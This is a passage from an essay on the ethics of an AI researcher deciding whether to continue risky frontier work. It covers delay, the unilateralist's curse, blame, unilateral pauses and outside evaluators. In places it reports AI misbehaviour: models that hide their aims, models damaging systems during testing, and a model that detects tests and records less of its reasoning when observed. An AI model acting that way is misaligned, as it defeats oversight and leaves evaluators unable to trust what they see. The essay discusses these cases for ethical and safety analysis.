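We can use the same invented numbers to work out when this objection succeeds. If the whole field stopped for a year, and the benefits came a year later, 12 million people would die who would otherwise have lived, or about 0.15% of everyone alive. If we count only living people, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. A risk of 0.1% is too small for any delay to do that. If the risk is 1%, the year's delay has to remove about 15% of it, and if the risk is 10%, only about 1.5%.

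A supporter of delay therefore has to say what people would do with the time. A year's delay may not reduce the risk if nobody learns how to make AI systems safer, and it could raise the risk if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. Someone who expects safety research to make good progress in that year, and who thinks the risk is anywhere near 10%, has a strong case for delay. The case is stronger if doctors can have many of the benefits of AI without the most dangerous systems, because a pause in the largest training runs would then lead to far fewer than 12 million deaths.

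*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who weighs greater wealth against the risk of extinction when deciding, on humanity's behalf, whether to develop AI that can do every valuable task better than people. In the model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if nobody could get the risk down to zero. This is because the model assumes a realistic aversion to risk, which means the benefits of a much richer world don't justify gambling with everyone's survival. The result can change if welfare can keep rising without limit as people get richer.

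That is a better answer to someone who wants AI for economic growth than to someone who wants it for cures. The planner can also stop the whole field, which the example researcher can't. If she leaves, her company may replace her within weeks, so she would give up less of the benefit and remove less of the risk than calculated above.

### Very small chances of vast harm

Another objection is that this kind of arithmetic can justify anything. If an outcome is bad enough, multiplying its badness by a tiny probability still gives a large number. Someone could demand that the researcher give up her career because of a one in a trillion chance of destroying a future with trillions upon trillions of people in it. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous reward makes it reasonable to commit yourself to belief in God. By Jeffrey's arithmetic,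 if the reward is worth a thousand times the effort, a probability of 0.001 is enough to justify the commitment.

The objection has little force against the field-level risk. Few people would board an airliner that had a one in a thousand chance of crashing, and that is the low estimate in this dispute. The objection seems stronger against her own contribution to the risk, which is between one in a billion and one in ten million. But if a million projects each add a millionth of the risk, and everyone ignores their own share because it is tiny, together they ignore all of it. Because her share is so small, she has reason to expect her decision to matter little and to avoid extreme sacrifices that would achieve almost nothing, but not to count the share as zero.

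A researcher deciding whether to stop her project needs a reason to think that it makes things worse rather than better. Anyone can invent a story in which stopping causes the catastrophe, for example because a less careful company hires her team. If she has no more reason to believe that story than one in which continuing causes it, the two cancel out, however many lives each involves. A claim that AI systems trained in a certain way tend to hide their aims is different, because researchers can look for evidence and find that the claim is more likely than its opposite.

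Taking small probabilities seriously also doesn't commit her to avoiding the worst possible outcome no matter what she gives up. Statisticians call that rule minimax. It ignores probabilities, so she would have to stop whether the probability was 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. Jeffrey calls it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He suspected that such caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained when.

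The objection is right about sabotage and fraud. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone could use these calculations to justify either. Even if such acts were sometimes worthwhile in theory, the people most likely to commit them would be those who most overestimate the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several people can act alone, the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the value of acting. This problem also affects researchers who think their work is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare the problem to an auction in which the winner pays too much because the highest bid usually comes from the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

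In their model, each person wants to do what is best for everyone, but estimates the value of an act with a random error. The errors follow a bell curve, so people are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If the act is in fact harmful by one standard deviation of these errors, a lone judge will mistakenly think it beneficial, and go ahead, 16% of the time. If five people judge it independently and any of them can act, the chance that nobody goes ahead is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With 20 judges, this rises to 97%, though none of them is selfish or more optimistic on average than the lone judge.

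AI developers don't judge independently. If five of them all relied on the same mistaken argument, they would be no more likely to go wrong than one, so the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead should lie somewhere between 16%, the figure for a single developer, and 58%, the figure for five independent ones. Companies also expect to make money from going ahead, though, which could make all of them too optimistic. The example researcher usually can't start a large training run by herself, so the unilateralist's curse applies mainly to her company. But she may be able to publish a new training method on her own, and many other people may have found the same method and kept quiet.

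Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should ask what it would mean if her decision were the one that mattered. If another laboratory will do the same thing next month anyway, her decision makes little difference. If nobody else would do it, that may be because everyone else who considered it thought it too harmful, which is evidence that she has misjudged it. A researcher whose work would change a lot therefore cannot use the common defence that someone else would do it anyway, and she has a new reason to doubt that the work is safe.

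She can allow for this by acting only if the act looks good by some margin. In one version of the model, where four people could act, that margin should be at least one standard deviation for each of them. An act harmful by one standard deviation then happens about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while an equally beneficial act still happens about 94% of the time. But to set the margin correctly, she would have to know how many others could act and how large their errors tend to be.

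People can also agree not to act alone. If the five judges vote and accept the result, the chance that the harmful act goes ahead falls from 58% to 3%. Even letting the tallest of the five decide would reduce it to 16%. Bostrom and his co-authors sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", since it lets people keep their own opinions. They cite the pause in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar meeting as an example. If no vote is possible, a researcher can estimate how one would turn out, though people often overestimate how many others share their views.

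It isn't obvious who should vote on AI. Giving a vote only to people who can train the largest models would leave out those who gave up such work because they thought it dangerous. The people who would bear the risk might also claim a vote, and nearly all of them work outside AI. Deferring to national law doesn't fully solve the problem, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology can go ahead alone.

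Society often guards against the curse without anyone thinking about it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should send it on for testing, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks individuals need to be more careful where such protection is missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. He put future AI in all three categories, but not the AI of 2016. The example researcher can ask who would catch her mistake if she made one. In the break-ins of summer 2026, the models did their damage during testing, the stage that was supposed to catch problems.

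### When deference blocks good acts and warnings

Deferring to colleagues also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, lists people who did a great deal of good by acting against prevailing opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already conform too much and that a principle of conformity would slow progress in every field.

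Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the objection that deferring to the group can stop people from acting alone when they should. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember people who were right to act alone and forget those who were wrong, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done more good than harm in times when people were too obedient.

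The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can stop a project, because good projects are then blocked too often. Suppose a project's benefit equals one standard deviation of the error in each person's estimate of it. If five people each have a veto and their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will wrongly block it. A laboratory that let any worried employee cancel any project would therefore lose many good ones. A majority vote guards fairly well against both wrongly blocking a project and wrongly going ahead with one, provided the voters don't all share the same mistake.

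A researcher needs to defer less to her colleagues when she gives a warning than when she starts a training run. If she announces that a model has started to deceive its testers and she is wrong, her colleagues can check and say so, and the main harm is some alarm and wasted time. If she keeps quiet because most of her team disagrees, people outside the team never get to judge her claim. A rule that silenced her would also make the majority's opinion less reliable, since agreement is weak evidence when people have hidden their doubts. Warnings that contain dangerous details are an exception. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought that nuclear secrecy did more harm. An AI researcher can usually report that a danger exists without explaining how to produce it.

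### Pursuing an idea without believing it

Science may need people who hold out against the majority. In the 1950s, most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, after a large study failed to find any. Two Australian researchers revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If a few more people had kept working on the idea, patients might have had a cure decades earlier.

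Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, uses a mathematical model to study how scientists can avoid dropping a good theory too soon. In the model, it helps if they learn about one another's results slowly or if some of them start out with extreme beliefs, but a group with both features never settles on the right answer. He concludes that disagreement should last long enough to give each theory a fair trial, and then end. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that the things that keep scientists from agreeing too soon can delay agreement on a successful theory.

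A scientist can work on a minority view without believing it. Fleisher (2018), in *Rational Endorsement*, describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think its colours warn predators that it is poisonous, and she agrees that this is more likely. But few people are working on the rival idea that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she works on it, defends it in print and sticks to it when others object. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it. Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement, and thinks it is rational because research as a whole benefits from it.

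The example researcher can take the same attitude to the claim that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If she defends it as well as she can, her worried colleagues will have to improve their arguments. One of those colleagues can likewise spend a year looking for signs of hidden aims in models, even if he expects to find none.

This licence covers arguing and investigating, but it gets weaker when a mistake would harm other people. Research benefits from a wide range of views partly because the ones that fail do little damage. If Ellie is wrong, she loses some years of work, and entomologists learn something about moths. But if the example researcher starts a dangerous training run because she has endorsed the view that it is safe, she could harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

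Endorsement also lets Ellie stick to her theory despite strong contrary evidence, and defend it even though she thinks it is probably false. Either would be reckless in a safety decision. Fleisher limits endorsement to research and says that moral reasons override it. So when the example researcher's manager asks whether the run is safe enough to start, she should tell him the probability she believes, even if she defends a different one in seminars.

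## What the researcher is responsible for

Suppose the example researcher tells her manager that she puts the risk at 0.1%, and the training run goes ahead. Years later, a system developed from that run helps cause a disaster, and the survivors want to know whom to blame. She knew that colleagues she respected had put the risk a hundred times higher. Is she excused because she sincerely thought they were wrong?

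### Recklessness and negligence

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, published in 1962 as a pattern for US state laws, defines two ways of being at fault for harm that nobody intended. A person is reckless if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". She is negligent if she should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. Either way, her conduct must fall grossly short of how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in her situation, given the purpose of her conduct and what she knew. The two definitions also describe quite well how people blame each other in ordinary life. Whether a court could convict an AI researcher is a separate question.

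No particular probability makes a risk substantial and unjustifiable. A surgeon may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient would certainly die without it. But it is reckless to point a revolver with a thousand chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger for fun, even though the chance of killing him is only 0.1%.

The researcher isn't reckless about her colleague's 10% estimate, because she can't consciously disregard a risk she doesn't believe in. But she does believe her own estimate of 0.1%, and if her project adds a millionth of that risk, she is knowingly taking a one in a billion chance of a catastrophe. That may be justified if the project does enough good and she has taken the obvious precautions. If she has never asked whether it does enough good, she could be reckless even by her own estimate. She would also be reckless if she said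 0.1% in meetings while privately suspecting the risk was nearer 5%.

Negligence is the more likely charge, because a reasonable person who knew her colleagues' estimates would take them into account. Suppose a chemist is sure that a faint smell in the laboratory isn't gas, but three colleagues say it is. If she lights the burner without checking, her sincerity does little to excuse her.

It would be hard to call her low estimate a gross failure in itself. About half of the researchers who answered the largest recent survey put the risk below 10%, and some able people have argued at length that AI will stay under control. Her critics have a better case against how she acted on the estimate. If she started the run without letting anyone who disagreed examine her reasoning, she behaved like the chemist, whether or not her estimate was right.

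### Blame for a sincere mistake

Some philosophers think sincere ignorance excuses far more than this. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. She is to blame for that only if she earlier failed to do something she should have done, such as looking into the matter. If she didn't realise then that she should look into it, we have to ask whether she was to blame for not realising, and so on. She is to blame only if, at some point, she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway. Other people can seldom tell whether this happened, so Rosen concludes that we should hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame.

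If the example researcher honestly believed that others had already refuted the arguments for danger, and that reading them would waste her time, Rosen's argument would probably excuse her. It would also excuse a man so arrogant that it never occurs to him he could be wrong. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from arrogance, laziness or dogmatism, even if they never noticed these faults were causing it.

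Alexander Guerrero disputes a different step. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), he argues that a person who isn't to blame for being uncertain can still be to blame for what he does while uncertain. If he knows that he doesn't know whether an animal has significant moral status, he is to blame for killing it unless he believes that something of real moral weight compels him to. Similarly, a hunter who can't tell whether a shape in the bushes is a deer or a person shouldn't fire, even if he isn't to blame for his uncertainty.

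The researcher can hardly claim to know that AI won't cause a catastrophe, so Guerrero's principle seems to apply to her. But in his main cases the act certainly kills something and the doubt is about how much that matters, whereas her project will almost certainly kill nobody. A principle that forbade every act with some unknown chance of killing would also forbid driving to work, so in her case it has to depend on how large the chance is and how good her reasons are. I think the principle still matters with those limits. If she says "I don't know how dangerous this is", she has given a reason for caution, and she can't also use it as an excuse for going ahead.

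Neither philosopher's view does much to excuse a researcher who avoids the arguments. Suppose a colleague has twice sent her a paper on how training could go wrong. Each time she put it off for something more urgent, partly because she suspected the paper would make her job harder to enjoy. She had at least some idea at the time that she ought to read it, which may be the knowing wrongdoing that Rosen requires for blame.

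W. K. Clifford described someone like the researcher in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner worries that his old ship needs repairs. He talks himself out of his doubts by remembering how many storms it has survived, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who die when it sinks. Clifford thinks the owner is guilty of their deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he got that belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

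It is less clear how much she should be blamed for the harm itself. If reading the paper carefully would have left her estimate at 0.1%, the run would have gone ahead anyway, and avoiding the paper made no difference to anyone else. She would still be to blame for avoiding it, but the case for blaming her for the disaster would be weaker. However, nobody can know what she would have concluded, and she is responsible for that uncertainty.

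### "Someone else would do it"

Many researchers would answer that it makes little sense to blame them, since the work would go ahead without them. This is often nearly true. If a researcher leaves at the start of a five-year project and her company replaces her after three months with someone equally good, the project loses only about 5% of what she would have contributed. But companies pay pretraining researchers very well because they don't expect the next candidate to be equally good, and a researcher negotiating her salary presumably doesn't expect that either.

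Even being completely replaceable may not excuse the researcher. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A hundred researchers who build a dangerous system are in a similar position if each could have been replaced by one of the others.

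The defence is relevant to what she would achieve by stopping, and so to how much she should sacrifice to stop, but it doesn't prevent harmful work from being harmful.

### "My share is negligible"

Ignoring every tiny chance can mean ignoring a large one, as with the million projects that each add a millionth of the risk. Parfit gives the example of an engineer who disregards each part of a nuclear reactor because it has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day.

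In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. Once they have all pressed it, the victims are in agony. Parfit thinks all the torturers act wrongly, even though none of them makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

Shelly Kagan reaches a similar conclusion by considering expected effects in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens die, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether she is that one should expect her purchase to cause one chicken's death on average. Critics such as Mark Budolfson reply that real supply chains contain a lot of waste, which can absorb a single purchase, so the expected effect may be far below one chicken.

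If three laboratories are about to find the same training method, a fourth team that finds it may add little to the risk, but a project that opens a new line of work could add much more than an average share. The researcher therefore has to estimate her own share, as she would for expected deaths.

People who only pay for AI products also contribute to the companies that build them. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander draws a parallel between building frontier models and using them. The blogger thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, finds the comparison appalling, because one subscription has a far smaller economic effect than working on the models. He seems right about the size of the difference. The same principle applies in both cases, but a contribution thousands of times larger needs a much better reason.

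### "Better that careful people build it"

Bernard Williams described a version of this defence in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams resisted the conclusion that George must accept, because that reasoning treats George's convictions as one more item to be weighed. Many people would still think he should take the job if he really would slow the work down.

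A careful researcher could do more good than George, because other companies may copy her company's practices. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. The blogger replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into racing faster towards superintelligence, so it has to count both effects.

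Critics doubt that the careful people stay careful. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, Marcus accuses Anthropic of talking about an option to pause that it never means to use, while citing less cautious developers as its reason to rush ahead. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, telling Shapira in an interview that nobody who is serious about safety can work at Anthropic.

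That seems too sweeping, since a researcher who finds a fault in a model's safeguards makes the model safer, whoever employs her. But the defence needs evidence that her company takes care even when this puts it at a disadvantage. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If a company is careful only while its rivals are, its researchers have little reason to think that the world is better off with it in the lead.

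The example researcher also has trouble using this defence consistently. If there are careless developers who would make AI much more dangerous, the risk from the whole field is probably higher than 0.1%.

### Whether a company could stop on its own

The argument that careful builders should keep going assumes that a company that stopped would hand the lead to someone worse. Geoffrey Irving, who thinks companies overstate the coordination problem, describes a way to stop without doing that. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company halt its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research, on terms it defines itself. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if the other companies didn't follow.

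Under this plan, if a company with a six-month lead paused for two months and its rivals kept going, it would still be about four months ahead. It would also have gained some time for safety work and tested whether its rivals were willing to stop. OpenAI has shown that a pause is possible: it halted its largest training run for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and remained one of the leading companies.

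Other evidence suggests that some of the obstacles are smaller than companies imply. Shapira reports in *Special Report* that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) finds it odd that people who say AI poses a huge and imminent risk would be unable to coordinate with each other. Amodei argues that companies need a waiver from competition law before they can slow down together. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that any of them can slow down without permission (both views are in the Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*). Irving's plan needs only one company to act, so it largely avoids the legal problem Amodei raises.

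Alexander gives the best answer to Irving. He supports a pause that all the major developers join, but thinks such an agreement probably won't happen. He also thinks that in many of the futures where humanity survives, companies that take alignment seriously are ahead when it matters, so anything that weakens those companies makes these futures less likely. Even thezvi, who disagrees with most of the essay, calls this its strongest point. A company that uses two months of its lead now can't use them later, when its models are more dangerous and the time would be more useful.

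Irving's condition is also hard to apply. Rivals might slow down a little, or announce a pause and continue in secret, and the company would have to decide whether that counted. Irving, who argues against agreements to pause if others do, points out that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. I think he still shows that "we can't stop alone" is too strong. A company could try a limited pause, and one that refuses should explain why keeping its lead for later is worth more. Alexander's answer gives a reason for keeping the lead, but it depends on the company later using that lead to slow down.

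The researcher can't pause her company by herself, but she can ask her managers which of these arguments they accept. If they have no answer, she can stop repeating the excuse about competition.

### What she owes even if she keeps her view

Some duties don't depend on who is right about extinction. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, last revised in 2018, covers several of them. It calls for thorough evaluation of a system's risks and extraordinary care with machine learning. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should keep reassessing them as people use the system, or not deploy it. The association can expel members who break the code, but people can train models without being members.

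Studying the opposing case is the researcher's least demanding responsibility, taking perhaps a week of reading and a few conversations. She is obliged to do it because, if she is wrong, her mistake could harm people who never had a chance to check her reasoning. It also removes the most obvious reason to call her negligent.

Next, she should write down what evidence would change her mind. Otherwise she could easily explain away each new finding by persuading herself that she had expected it. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A researcher who had written that she relied on such tests would have to raise her estimate of the risk.

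A researcher should report her confidence honestly, because other people will act on it. If she tells a manager or a regulator that the risk is 0.1%, she should add that colleagues with similar training put it at 10%, and say roughly how she reached her figure. She may lose some influence by doing this, since people prefer a confident adviser to one who mentions the other side.

### Outside review, and what the companies have allowed

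Outside review takes time, and reviewers may find something embarrassing. A researcher still has reason to accept it, because she is badly placed to notice her own bias, and having a stake in whether her work is safe makes this worse.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that, besides testing models, embedded evaluators could follow decisions about training, speak directly to employees and verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments.

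Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive such access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms were these:

| Evaluator | Company | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by six people with access like that of in-house risk teams | No customer data, privileged documents or model architecture |
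| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Search for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, testing whether models subvert control | Restrictions on which staff they can talk to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six-week review of alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
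| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is less independent because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

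OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessing groups seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

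The assessors did win one useful right, which is to publish the conditions and limits of their work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Readers will then be able to tell whether assessors who found nothing wrong had been allowed to look.

A researcher can somewhat improve a weak review arrangement. If assessors may speak only to approved staff, she can ask to be approved and suggest her own project for review. This may carry some risk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

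### Changing work, speaking out and leaving

A researcher who moves to less risky work may give up years of specialised skill. She still has reason to move if she could achieve most of the same good, because the extra risk is then hard to justify even at 0.1%. The biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria could still make useful mirror molecules. An AI researcher might be able to make existing models cheaper or more reliable for hospitals instead of training larger ones. Her duty to move is much weaker if no such work exists, or if it would speed up the development of larger models just as much.

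Speaking publicly exposes a researcher to criticism from her employer and from strangers, but the people who would bear the risk can't weigh a dispute they never hear about. She needn't pretend to be alarmed, and can say that she thinks the danger is small, that respected colleagues disagree, and that outsiders should have a say.

Signing a joint letter is easier than speaking alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of the leading AI companies, later passed 1,300 signatures, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that the world could gain time if it needed to. That is a more modest request than the plea to slow AI down that Information Age described, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can sign it without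 contradicting herself. Signing was also safe, since the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

If a researcher's company is hiding a specific danger, she has a much stronger duty to speak out. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, professionals must report signs of risk, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The code also warns that careless reports can do harm, so she should check her facts first.

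Leaving usually costs the most, as Coxon's unvested shares show. The researcher has no duty to leave merely because her colleagues are worried, since otherwise every dispute would oblige one side to resign. She should leave if staying would require her to mislead people about the risk, or if her own estimate of it becomes too high for her to justify the work and her company won't give her anything safer to do.

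### The employer and the state

The researcher's company is responsible for decisions she can't make, such as whether to start a training run, how much to spend on safeguards and whether to let outsiders look. Anthropic accepts that bringing in evaluators doesn't reduce its accountability. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei says AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI laws.

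Two people can each be fully to blame for the same disaster, like Parfit's two gunmen. This can happen when a researcher gives her manager a careless estimate of the risk and he is glad not to question it. But if she warns him and he ignores her, he is to blame and she may not be. In a large organisation, it is easy for each to blame the other afterwards. He can say that the experts called the run safe, and she can say that management made the decision. A written record of who estimated the risk, who objected and who approved the run would make that harder.

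Only governments can impose the same limits on every company in a country, which would remove much of the fear of stopping first. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that companies which profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. So far much of the US government's response has relied on voluntary commitments, including the companies' promise in the September accord to use outside auditors. States have begun to go to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, with its attorney general alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

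The researcher is responsible even though the state is too, because legislators and judges depend on people like her to find out what the systems can do. If she tells them that everyone competent agrees with her, they may set rules for a danger no one has described to them.
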